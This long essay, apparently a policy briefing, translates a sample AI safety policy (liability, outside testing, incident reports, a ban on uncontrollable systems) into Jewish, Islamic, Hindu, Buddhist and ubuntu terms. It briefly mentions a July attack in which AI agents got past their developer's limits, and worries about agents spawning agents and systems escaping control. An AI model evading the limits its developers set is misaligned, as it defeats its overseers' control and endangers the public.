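A rabbi with a new question usually looks for an old case that resembles it, then asks whether the two are alike in the way that matters. For a machine that injures people, the obvious case is the ox in Exodus 21. If an ox with no record of goring kills a neighbor's ox, the two owners share the loss. If the owner knew the animal was dangerous and didn't guard it, he pays in full. Under the Mishnah, a legal collection from about the year 200, an ordinary ox counts as dangerous after witnesses have testified against it on three days, while lions, bears and snakes count as dangerous from the start (Bava Kamma 2:4 and 1:4).

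For AI, incident reports would take the place of the witnesses. A company with three reports of the same failure on file could not claim that the fourth was unexpected. An advocate could also argue that the most capable models should be classed with the lions, so that their makers owe full damages from the first injury. The company would reply that its model should be classed with the oxen, and someone would have to examine the model to settle the dispute. The Mishnah also records a dispute over whether an ox keeps its bad record when it passes from a guardian's care to the owner's (4:4), which is close to the question of whether a new version of a model inherits the record of the previous one.

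The duty to fence a roof applies earlier, before anyone has fallen. Anyone who builds a house must put a parapet around the roof, so that nobody falls and brings bloodguilt on the house (Deuteronomy 22:8). In the Talmud, Rabbi Natan extends the verse to vicious dogs and rickety ladders, which people may not keep at home (Bava Kamma 15b). The rule therefore covers both dangers an owner can fence and dangers he must get rid of. The second kind is the better precedent for the sample policy's clause against building what nobody can control. The verse doesn't provide for an inspector. Kosher supervision is a closer model for outside testing, since an outside expert can walk into a factory's kitchen unannounced. Most Jewish audiences will also know that the factory usually pays the supervisor, which is the model's weak point.

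A golem is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life. In the Talmud, Rava makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to dust (Sanhedrin 65b). Loss of control came into the stories later. In a seventeenth-century account, the golem of Rabbi Elijah of Chelm, in Poland, grows so large that he struggles to reach the letters on its forehead that keep it alive. When he erases one, the clay collapses and crushes him. The story is a good illustration of the danger of shutting down a system too late. But it is legend, not law, and Rava's colleagues don't condemn him for making a golem. In JNS's *The creeping dangers of AI*, an Orthodox rabbi asks whether ChatGPT is a golem and leaves the question open.

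The most thorough Jewish legal opinion on autonomous machines is *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019). Nevins wrote it for the law committee of Conservative Judaism, a movement between Reform and Orthodoxy whose name does not refer to politics, and the committee approved it 18 to 0. He considers whether Jews are liable for what machines do on their behalf, whether machines may make life-or-death decisions, and whether a robot could ever count as a person.

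Nevins's argument about liability starts from a rule in Jewish law that someone who sends another person to commit a crime generally escapes legal guilt, because the messenger should have refused. The Talmud contrasts this with a thief whose courtyard "steals" a goat when the animal wanders in. The courtyard has no duties and cannot refuse, so the guilt stays with its owner. In a passage that Scribe Quarterly (2025) reprinted, Nevins says whipping a self-driving car for murder would be as absurd as punishing the courtyard. A company that says "the system decided" is therefore in a worse position than one that blames an employee.

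Nevins allows that a machine might be more like an animal, in which case the owner's responsibility varies with how such machines typically behave. He also gives the best argument against strict human control. Driver error causes about 90 percent of the more than 30,000 road deaths in the United States each year, so if machines drove more safely, using them might become a duty. In his own summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, he still concludes that a human must remain responsible, above all in matters of life and death. The two points are compatible because a machine can do the driving while a person or company is responsible for any crash.

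### Kalman's claim that Jewish thought is distinct

David Zvi Kalman, a scholar of Judaism and technology, thinks that religious statements on AI mostly repeat what everybody already believes. In *On AI, Jewish Thought Has Something Distinct to Say* (2024), he looks for disagreements instead. Although the Future of Life Institute published the essay, it isn't campaign material for a ban on superintelligence.

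His main example is the image of God. He says Southern Baptists attribute it only to biological humans, including embryos. In his reading of Judaism, a person's value also depends partly on what others perceive as human, and borderline cases have degrees of personhood. He concludes that people should seriously consider granting some personhood to machines that present themselves as people. He thinks this would protect human beings. If an AI can do what a person does, he would rather raise the AI's status than lower the person's. He recognizes that people with disabilities might lose status under this approach, and answers that both biology and behavior should count.

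He finds two more differences. Jews study sacred texts as a ritual, usually with a partner, so he expects AI to be used alongside the books in the study hall without replacing them. In theology, he prefers to see AI as humanity's child, because treating it as a god is far more dangerous. Developers worry that what they have made will go wrong despite its instructions, and he says Jews see the same problem in "all of history."

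The useful part for the sample policy is his inference that making humanlike software has something in common with creating human life, so developers must take extreme care. Comparing AI to a child is risky in a liability clause, because in the Mishnah a child who injures somebody pays nothing (Bava Kamma 8:4), and the rabbis generally did not make the father pay either. Nevins also holds that people must maintain the boundary between human and artificial life, which is hard to reconcile with degrees of personhood. Kalman doesn't present his view as the Jewish view. He writes that Judaism is decentralized and that most of its leaders don't yet understand the technology well enough to have an informed position.

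He also criticizes other Jews. In Sapir's *Judaism at the Speed of Technical Change* (2023), he complains that Jewish discussion of many technologies stops at whether people may use them on the Sabbath. Kalman (2024), in *Jews Aren't Loud Enough about AI*, adds that Jews can help others resist the excesses of AI only if they learn to speak in a language non-Jews understand. Non-Jews can follow the courtyard argument without having heard of the Talmud.

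### What the Jewish movements have said

No movement has adopted anything as close to the sample policy as the Alabama Baptists did. The Nevins opinion guides the Conservative movement's rabbis, though each decides questions of law for his or her own congregation. The Rabbinical Assembly, the movement's association of rabbis, lists six titles in its *Resolutions 2026* (2026), and none mentions AI.

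Reform Judaism takes public positions by vote. Delegates from the movement's congregations pass resolutions, as does its conference of rabbis, according to Beth Israel Bellingham, a Reform congregation. Neither body appears to have passed a resolution on AI yet, but the rabbis' CCAR Journal has published essays on it, including one on the morality of generative AI and one on what happens to rabbis' authority. For advocates who want an official Jewish endorsement, the Reform process is the clearest but also the slowest.

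Orthodox Jews are divided over AI, but mostly not over how to regulate it. In June 2023, 25 rabbis from the Haredi, or strictly Orthodox, community banned AI chatbots as full of heresy, according to Sapir's *Jewish Technophobia*. Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* reports that on January 4, 2026, Rabbi Elya Ber Wachtfogel brought more than a dozen colleagues together in Lakewood, New Jersey, and Haredi and Hasidic leaders announced an emergency fast day over AI. These rabbis fear what chatbots do to faith, and their remedy is for their own people to stay away, which requires nothing of AI companies, so they are not obvious allies for a campaigner.

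Elsewhere in Orthodoxy, most of the rabbis whom Jewish Action, the Orthodox Union's magazine, interviewed said the question is how to use AI, not whether to. One uses it regularly but never to prepare a sermon. Marcus, a former student at MIT's AI laboratory from the small Reconstructionist movement, wants more than careful use. *The Power and Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, by Marcus, recalls that gene-splicing researchers agreed in 1975 to stop until they could contain any new pathogen. In fact, they had paused the year before and used the 1975 meeting to set conditions for starting again. The actual sequence is a better precedent than Marcus's version for the fourth clause, which would let developers build a powerful system once somebody can control it.

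Outsiders often take the first rabbi they meet as a spokesman for Judaism, or treat a Jewish civil rights organization as a religious authority. They can also misjudge whom a legal ruling binds. Halakha binds Jews, so a rabbi's ruling on machines is not law for a company in San Francisco. Jewish law does, however, expect every nation to set up courts and enforce justice, and this is the natural way to connect a rabbi's reasoning to public law. Kalman sees an advantage in Judaism having no center. He says in a post quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *14 mostly Jewish thoughts on the Pope's AI Encyclical* (2026) that Judaism's smallness allows "lots of little experiments" with AI theology and policy.

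### Five Islamic concepts and what follows from each

The most detailed Islamic legal discussion of AI is by AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organization, published in June. They want Muslims to judge a technology's purpose and design from the start, because scholars responded to social media only after its harms had set in. Several of the policies below go further than the paper does.

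*Khilafa*, or stewardship, is humanity's role as God's deputy. AbuTaleb and colleagues apply the term to engineers and executives, and to the electricity that AI consumes. They accept that an ordinary text prompt now takes only about 0.24 watt-hours, but total demand is still a serious problem because people send so many prompts. A law could require companies to publish their energy and water use, but the sample policy does not include this requirement.

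*Amana* means something held in trust for someone else. The Qur'an commands people to return trusts to those entitled to them (4:58), and Muhammad taught that everyone is a shepherd who will answer for the flock. In Islamic law (fiqh), a trustee must pay for a loss caused by carelessness but not for an accidental one. A company that holds other people's safety in trust should therefore have to record and report its failures, since otherwise outsiders can't tell an accident from carelessness.

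*Maslaha* is the public interest. Jurists weigh it against harm, as the Qur'an does in saying that the sin in wine outweighs its benefit (2:219). AbuTaleb and colleagues insist that scholars can't do this weighing unless they know what a system does. That supports outside testing, because a company's account of its system's benefits is poor evidence. But a government can claim that any project it favors is in the public interest. Al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, guarded against this by defining maslaha as protecting the aims of the law, rather than whatever people want.

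Those aims are the *maqasid*, classically listed as religion, life, intellect, family line and property. AbuTaleb and colleagues derive specific rules from the general aims in stages. Protecting the intellect implies that AI should support human reasoning and not deceive people into giving it up, so a chatbot should have to disclose its limits and refer personal religious questions to a qualified scholar. Testers could also use the list to decide what to look for, such as help with weapons (life), help with fraud (property) or AI companions that draw children away from their parents (family line).

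The no-harm rule comes from a saying of Muhammad, usually translated "no harm and no reciprocating harm". From it, jurists developed the maxim that preventing harm comes before securing benefits. Many jurists also accept *sadd al-dhara'i*, "blocking the means", which lets them forbid something harmless in itself because of what it can lead to. Together, these principles are the best Islamic support for the sample policy's fourth clause.

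AbuTaleb and colleagues distinguish the person who directly causes a harm from the person who sets it up, who is liable only if his act was itself wrong and firmly linked to the harm. In their view, an AI system can't be either, because both must be morally responsible humans. They also reject the comparison with a trained dog, which Nevins would have partly allowed. They argue that a dog has instincts, while developers can build limits, checks and human approval into an AI system, so a harmful failure usually traces back to someone's decision to release an immature system.

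That conclusion is sound, but July's attack on Hugging Face weakens its premise, because those agents got past the limits their developer had set. A defender can reply that releasing something one can't constrain is also negligent. The rule has a bigger gap when a criminal uses AI to attack a bank, because the criminal is then the direct cause and the developer owes nothing unless the release was itself wrong. A statute that spells out developers' duties would close the gap, because a developer who breached those duties would have done wrong.

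### A right to refuse AI

Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge, objects to the whole debate about how to have a good future with AI, because the question assumes that AI is coming whatever people want and leaves them "to negotiate the terms of the surrender". In *The Future and the Artificial*, Chaudhary (2024) argues that a good future is one where people can refuse AI in products, services and institutions, individually and collectively, without any disadvantage.

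Chaudhary argues from two Qur'anic stories about Moses. In one, Pharaoh's sorcerers help prop up a tyrant by making ropes and staffs look alive. Chaudhary compares them to engineers who give software the appearance of a mind while hiding the data centers and low-paid workers behind it. In the other, a man called al-Samiri persuades the people to melt down their gold and make a calf that lows, and they worship it. Chaudhary says AI companies similarly melt down humanity's books and art to make their models.

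As law, the individual right could let the woman whose housing support the software refused ask for a caseworker to decide instead. Some version of that is feasible. "Without any disadvantage" is much harder to guarantee, because an employee who refuses AI may get less done than colleagues who use it, and an employer will notice. The collective right would let a school district or a country decline AI, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a dangerous system that somebody else builds, so it can't replace the sample policy. Chaudhary also doesn't share the fear behind the fourth clause, since he thinks the claims about the true nature of such systems are exaggerated. Campaigners who quote him in support of a ban on superintelligence would be using his conclusion without his reasons.

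### Declarations by Muslim scholars, and who may issue them

The nearest thing to a worldwide ruling comes from the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists under the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which met in Doha in May 2025. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a different starting point, holding that developing and using AI is permissible by default, subject to six conditions. Among other things, AI's purpose and funding must be lawful, it must bring benefit and prevent harm, it must not threaten individual, social or national security, and its users must be honest and keep proper documentation. The jurists did not mention outside testers or a red line for uncontrollable systems. They recommended a study of whether AI could have legal personality, which bears on the liability clause.

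ICESCO, the Islamic world's counterpart to UNESCO, wrote an AI charter with Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, SDAIA, and 53 member countries approved it in March 2025, according to ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026). The two bodies signed an agreement that December to put it into practice (ICESCO, 2025). In the planning paper, ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), officials described AI as a continuation of Islam's scientific traditions. They were at least as worried about missing out on AI's benefits as about harm, and feared that Muslim countries would get only 2 percent of the global benefits by 2030.

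Individual leaders have gone further, though in general terms. Abdallah bin Bayyah, who chairs the UAE's fatwa council, said responsibility for AI is collective and transnational and called for turning "principles into legislation", according to Gulf Today's *UAE Council for Fatwa chairman seeks global ethical framework for artificial intelligence* (2025). In Fez in April 2026, the head of the Muslim World League called for an ethical framework for AI, according to Arab News' *Muslim World League chief calls for ethical framework governing AI* (2026). The scholars are most specific about religion itself. Egypt's fatwa authority ruled in January 2026 that Muslims may not rely on AI alone to interpret the Qur'an, according to Aaj News' *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026).

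A fatwa is a qualified scholar's answer to a question, influential but not legally binding, as Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* explains. Outsiders often mistake it for a decree, and they also misunderstand who holds religious authority. An imam leads prayers and may have no training to issue fatwas. The fatwa councils of Egypt and the UAE are state bodies, so their views on regulation may follow their governments' plans. Most Shia Muslims follow a senior jurist of their own, and the Doha resolution doesn't bind them. The National's opinion piece *The Islamic world should establish a Fatwa Council for AI* (2025) calls for a special council, which suggests that Muslims themselves see no single authority on the subject.

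AbuTaleb and colleagues warn non-specialists not to draw conclusions from their method by themselves. A campaign can therefore ask a qualified scholar whether Islamic law requires the sample policy, but it shouldn't announce that it does.

### Risks that Saudi rules overlook

Declarations at this level can miss what worries parents. In *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth*, Alzahrani and Sharma (2026) interviewed 13 parents, 10 teachers and 8 young people in Saudi Arabia and analyzed 736 posts from Reddit and 1,262 from X. One user reported that ChatGPT had altered a verse of the Qur'an, and another that it had allowed drinking water during the Ramadan fast. One parent lets their children look up religious matters on Google but not on ChatGPT, because a confusing list of links sends the children to a parent for help and a fluent answer doesn't.

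Privacy also worked differently, because Saudi families treat anything one member reveals as exposing the whole family. Children told chatbots about quarrels at home and their parents' separation. People buy shares in a ChatGPT account from strangers to save money, and one buyer found a girl's photographs and somebody's medical details in the chat history.

Saudi Arabia has no AI-specific law. Its data protection law treats children like anybody else, and Alzahrani and Sharma argue that it assumes one user per account. SDAIA, which helped write the Riyadh Charter for 53 countries, has issued only non-binding AI guidelines at home. The sample is small, the researchers recruited partly through people they knew, and nobody checked the stories on social media. Account sharing surely happens in other countries too. Still, a tester in California would probably not think to look for these risks.

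*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, including Kalman, 2026) tested five AI models on 555 moral dilemmas from seven religious traditions and one secular one. When users didn't mention their faith, the advice on the Sunni Muslim dilemmas went, on balance, against Sunni teaching. Adding one line that identified the user as a practicing believer raised the score for agreement with that teaching by half a point on a scale from -1 to +1. The judges were AI models, and one of them was also among the five tested. Even so, outside testers could run something similar if the law lets communities suggest what to test.

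### The sample policy in both vocabularies

A Jewish version might read:

> Whoever builds a house must fence the roof before anyone falls (Deuteronomy 22:8). Those who build the most powerful AI should likewise not build what they cannot safeguard, and they should let others inspect the safeguards and report failures. They should also say who will pay for the harm, because a machine cannot carry the guilt of the people who sent it.

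The last sentence is the weakest step. Rabbi Natan's vicious dog was a danger everyone could recognize, while nobody has seen a system permanently escape control. The rabbis also applied a verse, "the Lord protects the simple" (Psalm 116:6), to risks that the public commonly takes, and Rabbi Moshe Feinstein used it in the 1960s when he declined to forbid smoking. Many later rabbis forbade smoking as the medical evidence grew. An advocate should expect the same reluctance to forbid, and bring evidence about particular systems instead of more precedents.

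A Muslim version might read:

> Everyone who holds power is a shepherd and will answer for the flock. Those who make the most powerful AI hold other people's lives in trust. They should let others examine it, so that its benefit can be weighed against its harm. They should also tell the truth when it fails and name who will make good the damage. There must be no harm and no returning of harm, so they should not build what no one can restrain.

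Here too the fourth clause is the weakest. Jurists who apply the principle of blocking the means to harm ask how likely the harm is, and their standard example is that growing grapes isn't forbidden just because somebody might make wine. If AI research is as unlikely to lead to uncontrollable AI as a vineyard is to lead to drunkenness, the principle doesn't apply. The Doha jurists also treat permissibility as the default, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the prohibition.

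Both versions leave out human dignity, though a sentence about the housing claim could include it as *kavod ha-briyot* or *karama*. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* describes a statement in which Jewish leaders joined Christians in endorsing human control of AI.

### Believers who see no religious ground

Many observant people would agree with none of this, or would agree as citizens and see no reason to bring religion into it. Asked in January 2026 about President Trump's remark that whoever wins the AI war will lead the world, the Orthodox rabbi Gil Student called the matter outside his expertise and deferred to business and defense experts who think the future lies with AI (Rabbinical Alliance of America, 2026). He concluded that children need to learn to use it. Haji Surkhay Mammadli, a cleric in Baku, said the issue is the same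 for AI as for the internet, telephones and television (Modern.az, *How does Islam view artificial intelligence?*, 2026).

If AI is a tool like any other, the old law of tools already covers it, and a believer can reasonably ask why it needs its own policy. That objection has little force against the liability clause, which mostly applies the old law. It is stronger against outside testing and the red line, because nobody asks for either for telephones. The advocate then has to show that AI differs from a telephone, for instance by describing the July attack. That is a factual argument, and a rabbi or mufti has no special authority in it. Student could be persuaded and sign as a citizen, but signing as a rabbi would mean claiming an expertise he has said he doesn't have.

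## Stating the case in Hindu, Buddhist and African terms

Jews, Christians and Muslims believe that God made human beings and gave them a special place in creation. Most statements on AI rely on that belief, or on a secular version of it, when they claim that every individual human has dignity and that machines have none. Hindus, Buddhists and people who reason from African traditions often accept the conclusion for different reasons. Many Hindus and Buddhists distinguish less sharply between humans and other creatures. Buddhists also deny that anyone has a fixed self to which dignity could belong, and some African philosophers hold that people become persons through other people. An advocate who only translates the word "dignity" will leave out most of what these audiences could add.

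### Dharma and a prayer for the intellect

Dharma roughly means duty, or the right order that duties uphold. Chinmay Pandya helps lead the All World Gayatri Pariwar, a Hindu movement that counts 100 million members. *A Hindu Perspective on AI Risks and Opportunities* (Pandya, 2024) describes dharma as guiding people toward the greater good and harmony in society and the cosmos. Hindu texts set out the duties of particular people, and a king's include protecting his subjects. An advocate can therefore ask what duty a developer has, and what a government owes people whom developers endanger, without first settling what makes a human being valuable.

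The same texts gave different castes different duties, and in the Bhagavad Gita (18:47) Krishna says that doing one's own duty badly is better than doing another's well. B. R. Ambedkar, whose caste others treated as untouchable, spent his life attacking this idea. He chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, whose preamble promises "the dignity of the individual", and in 1956 he left Hinduism for Buddhism. Many Dalits, as members of such castes now call themselves, still use the word "dignity" to argue against caste. An advocate who replaces "dignity" with "dharma" to sound more Indian may lose their support.

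Pandya's main worry is about free will. In his account, people grow spiritually by making choices and bearing the results (their karma), so a system that chooses for them blocks the way to liberation, or *moksha*. This objection would hold even if the system chose well. He uses the Sanskrit word *purushartha* for free will, but a learned Hindu may question this usage because the word more often names the four aims of life (duty, prosperity, pleasure and liberation).

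The movement takes its name from the Gayatri mantra, a verse of the Rig Veda that millions of Hindus recite daily. *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, an ABP Live opinion piece welcoming Pope Leo's encyclical, translates the mantra's last line as "May our intelligence be inspired and guided," and contrasts this request for a better mind with asking for power or success. The movement's founder taught that science gives power and spirituality gives direction. Both ideas support the claim that AI companies are gaining capability faster than wisdom. But the prayer concerns the intellect of the person praying and gives no way to tell when a company is wise enough to continue. The opinion piece fills this gap with a think tank's proposals, including cooperation between rival states on biosecurity and on keeping autonomous weapons from escalating a conflict.

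### Haridwar and the missing Hindu position

On September 16, 2025, the movement hosted a conference on AI and spirituality at its university in Haridwar, a pilgrimage city on the Ganges, ahead of India's AI Impact Summit. More than 200 experts from over 20 countries attended, according to All World Gayatri Pariwar's *Pre Summit Event AI Impact Summit 2026 Dev Sanskriti Vishwavidyalya*. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Om Birla, speaker of the lower house of India's parliament, said AI must not become a tool to control human beings, according to Daily Excelsior's *AI must be rooted in spiritual wisdom for societal good*. The organizers' key points include ethical guardrails, global frameworks and the use of AI to spread India's ancient wisdom, but not testing, incident reports or red lines.

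Other Hindus may doubt the danger itself. Katir (2026), in *Why Hindus Should be AI Optimists*, considers an AI catastrophe "profoundly unlikely" because he believes the gods steer the world past such dangers. Pandya fears that people without work will lose their purpose, whereas Katir thinks some will have time for meditation and pilgrimage, though he expects most to prefer entertainment. Both men reason from the goal of liberation. A Hindu could object to Katir that, in scripture, the gods also dissolve the world at the end of each cosmic cycle. Katir credits treaties with preventing nuclear disaster, so he could support the sample policy without giving up his optimism.

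Brahmavihari Swami is a senior monk of BAPS, a large Hindu organization with temples in many countries. IANS's *‘AI only invention going to change things within us’* reports that in October 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi to face AI with faith instead of fear, but to keep "the red lights that control it". He was troubled that AI agents can produce more agents, whereas a washing machine cannot make another washing machine.

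No Hindu body can decide between these views. *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (Das, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) describes Hinduism as a set of traditions that differ in philosophy, ritual, region and devotion. These differences affect how much worth each being is thought to have. In the Advaita school, every self is ultimately one with the divine, which gives all beings an enormous and equal worth. In the Dvaita school, souls are eternally distinct from God and from one another, and its founder, Madhva, taught that some are fit only for damnation. The ABP Live writer quotes Swami Vivekananda's line that every soul is potentially divine. Most modern Hindus probably like that line, but Madhva would have rejected it.

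Das and colleagues also interviewed 15 Bangladeshi Hindus. One, a 52-year-old woman who knew little of the scriptures, used AI to find verses about office stress and called it "kind of like a bridge". Others objected to chatbots that speak as gods, and to single confident answers where their traditions offer several. Das and colleagues want systems that disclose their limits and show these disagreements. A campaign leaflet that begins "Hinduism teaches" also presents one answer where Hindu traditions offer several.

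### Attention, craving and intention

Buddhists trace suffering to craving, and use "karma" to mean intentional action and its results. In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, Peter Hershock (2025), a philosopher at the East-West Center in Honolulu, applies both ideas to the business of AI. He argues that a company that captures people's attention learns what matters to them. It can use this to predict and then strengthen their wants, since craving keeps people coming back. The system thus comes to shape its users' intentions, and so their karma. People who can't direct their own attention can't freely form intentions either, and then "the line between choice and compulsion dissolves."

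This account fits the companion chatbot better than most theories of dignity do, because the company profits from teaching the child to crave. A later essay, *Intimacy as a Quality of Attending* (Hershock, 2026), adds that attention nourishes relationships. This suggests another loss, because the child's time with the chatbot is time away from friends and family. Besides the philosophy, a lawmaker would need experiments on how strongly AI systems change what people want.

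Hershock also separates the technical alignment problem from what he calls the alignment predicament. Even if engineers built AI systems that delivered exactly what people want, people's wants conflict, and the systems would amplify the conflicts along with the wants. Pope Leo objects that a few people choose the values for AI, but Hershock's worry would remain if everyone chose them. His remedy is an "ethical ecosystem" in which different traditions contribute to one another, as species do in a forest but not in a zoo. The idea is attractive but hard to write into legislation. His more practical principles, such as building AI that supports people's intelligent activity instead of taking it over, are advice for designers.

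### Worth without a fixed self

The Buddha taught that a person is a changing stream of bodily and mental events with no permanent self. If nothing has a fixed nature, it is odd to speak of worth built into each person's nature. It is also odd to tell Buddhists that AI differs from people because it has no self, since they believe people have none either.

Buddhist writers have several answers. Buddhistdoor Global's *Consciousness, Attention, and Intelligent Technology* holds that the teaching of non-self remains crucial and that people have "emancipatory rights" to cultivate freedom of attention and intention. Such a right protects people's ability to practice toward liberation, so it doesn't require a permanent self. In the 1990s, the scholar Damien Keown similarly based human dignity on people's capacity for goodness. Like other views that base dignity on a capacity, his raises the problem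 of humans who lack it, although many Buddhists in East Asia and Tibet would reply that every sentient being can become a buddha.

The eighth-century Buddhist monk Shantideva gave a reason to prevent suffering that doesn't depend on dignity. He argued that suffering has no ultimate owner, so nobody has a reason to prevent only their own. This covers every person and animal that an AI disaster would hurt, and it would cover an AI system if one could suffer. Other Buddhists do use the word "dignity". Avvenire's *Un patto tra le fedi per algoritmi “umani”* (2026), a commentary on an interfaith meeting in Paris, asserts that from a religious perspective, "including the Buddhist one", humans have a dignity that doesn't depend on productivity.

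*The Questions of King Milinda*, an ancient Buddhist dialogue, answers the objection that non-self lets wrongdoers escape because the person who did the deed no longer exists in quite the same form. In one of its examples, a man eats by lamplight and leaves the lamp burning, and it sets fire to the thatch and then to the whole village. He pleads that the flame he ate by was different from the one that burned the village. The king rules against him because the second flame came from the first. By the same reasoning, a developer should not escape responsibility for a model's harms by arguing that the model has changed since its release.

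### Ubuntu

Ubuntu is a southern African idea that a Zulu proverb sums up as "a person is a person through other people". National Record's *An African perspective on AI* reports that Anastasia Makunu, who approached the subject from law and communication, used ubuntu to argue that African societies depend on face-to-face relationships and communal listening, which artificial voices may weaken. Al Marzouqi, in *Why faith leaders must be at the table shaping African values*, observes that young Africans now ask AI the questions they once took to parents, pastors, imams and elders. On an ubuntu view, the elder loses something too, because answering is part of being an elder. The woman whose housing claim the software refused can likewise complain that the agency has stopped dealing with her as one person deals with another.

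Philosophers disagree about what ubuntu implies about human worth. Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that in African thought people become persons gradually, as they take up their obligations to the community, so an infant is not yet fully a person. Kwame Gyekye replied that the community can help people flourish but does not create their personhood. If Menkiti is right, a community could treat a lazy or rebellious member as less of a person, which most dignity statements were meant to rule out. In practice, people often appeal to ubuntu and dignity together. When South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in 1995, several judges cited both.

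### Abuja and Nairobi

Christian and Muslim leaders in Nigeria met in Abuja from November 19 to 21, 2024. In a communiqué covered in Nigerian Tribune's *Religious leaders lead conversation on Nigeria AI journey*, they said that faith communities know too little about AI and have too small a part in policy. They asked for training, a say in regulation and government help with projects such as computerized school examinations. They also wanted to make sure that technology "does not supplant the role of God in society". The word *ubuntu*, which comes from southern Africa, does not appear in the report. Nigerians have their own terms, such as the Yoruba *omoluabi*, a person of good character.

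The leaders in Abuja called AI "value-neutral" and said its effects depend on how people govern and apply it. That view leads naturally to rules for users, whereas the sample policy binds makers. Premium Times' *Religious bodies warn of AI being used to undermine religion* reports that Philip Jakpor, a Nigerian campaigner, said at a later event that indigenous cultures are eroding because companies train AI on data that promote Western viewpoints. If he is right, the makers put values into the system before anybody uses it, which is hard to reconcile with the leaders' view.

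The All Africa Conference of Churches (AACC) brought together 25 church leaders from across the continent in Nairobi on July 8 and 9, 2025. Its president, Lydia Neshangwe, gave a biblical reflection that drew on ubuntu, according to the AACC's *AACC and Future of Life Institute host faith leaders to a consultation* (2025). A speaker from the Future of Life Institute warned about artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental tasks) and power passing to corporations. The World Council of Churches' *African church leaders explore artificial intelligence* (2025) adds warnings about lost jobs, lost cultural and religious identity, and young people who use AI for emotional therapy. Lesmore Gibson Ezekiel, the AACC's director of programs, came closest to a red line when he said "not everything possible is morally and ethically appropriate for human wellbeing". The leaders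 agreed to set up a working group, teach AI in seminaries, write policy briefs for governments and the African Union, and draw up an African-centered ethical framework.

The sample policy hardly addresses these audiences' concern about dependence. Jakpor pointed out that the United States and China invest billions while Africa is largely absent because it lacks infrastructure, local data and money. The policy would make foreign companies safer but leave them just as powerful, and the outside testers would probably be foreign too. An African minister might also see a slowdown as rich countries locking in their lead. The policy wouldn't bind African developers, since none of them makes the most capable AI, but it could delay tools that African clinics want.

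*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes an African institute for research and testing, early warning systems with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum. It grounds these proposals in human rights and does not rely on ubuntu. A church that wants to support outside testing could ask for these measures.

### The sample policy in three vocabularies

A Hindu version might read:

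> Knowledge without wisdom brings suffering. Those who make the most powerful AI have a duty to the whole human family, so they should let others examine their work, tell the truth about its serious failures and name who will make amends for the harm. They should not give power to AI that no one can guide.

The last sentence will remind many Hindus of Bhasmasura, a demon who receives from Shiva the power to burn to ashes anyone whose head he touches. The demon at once tries it on Shiva. Vishnu then tricks the demon into touching his own head, so Katir could use the story too. This version of the case leaves out the injured person's right to bring a claim. Dharma defines what the company ought to do, and karma will bring it the consequences in this life or another, but neither gives an injured person money or a court hearing. The duty to admit outsiders is also the advocate's inference, and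 a developer could insist that conscience is enough.

A Buddhist version might read:

> What we build carries our intentions into other lives, and greed can hide those intentions from us. The makers of the most powerful AI should invite others to point out its faults, admit its serious failures and name who will repair the harm. They should not release anything that no one can call back, because countless beings would suffer.

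Buddhist monks have a good precedent for the second sentence. At the end of the annual rains retreat, each monk invites the others to name any fault they have seen, heard or suspected in him. Because the critics are fellow monks, though, a company could use the comparison to argue for reviewing itself. The argument for liability loses the most force in this version. Karma depends chiefly on intention, and monastic rules excuse many accidents, so a company that meant well might seem to owe little. An advocate needs King Milinda's ruling on the lamp to restore the argument.

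A version built on ubuntu might read:

> A person is a person through other people, and that includes people who build machines. Those who make the most powerful AI should let the people it will affect examine it, in Africa as elsewhere. They should tell those people when it goes badly wrong and name someone who will put things right. They should not build what no one can control, because a few people would then have decided for everyone.

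"In Africa as elsewhere" adds to the policy, and the advocate should say so or leave it out. "Put things right" is risky because it could be read as not requiring payment. After apartheid, South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, whose chairman Desmond Tutu often appealed to ubuntu, granted amnesty to people who fully disclosed political crimes. The amnesty also ended their victims' right to sue, and the family of the murdered activist Steve Biko was among those who challenged it in court and lost. A company could similarly offer an apology and a meeting with elders instead of money, so the legal text has to keep the word "pay".

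### Whose words these are

In his 2024 essay for the website of the Future of Life Institute, which also supported the Haridwar, Abuja and Nairobi meetings, Pandya warns that human beings are "slowly becoming irrelevant". In *The power of AI, guided by spirituality*, for readers of the Indian broadcaster Zee News, he calls technology neither good nor bad and says that people need to connect AI with human values instead of fearing it. He draws on his grandfather's teaching in both and clearly believes it himself, but he sounds much more alarmed in the essay for foreign readers.

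Hershock's essay appeared on the same website. He is a philosopher in Honolulu, so an advocate who takes the essay to a Thai monastery is bringing work from outside that community. *Navigating Disruption*, from INEB, a network of socially engaged Buddhists, sets different priorities. It proposes first teaching spiritual leaders to help people overwhelmed by digital life, and seeking global influence later.

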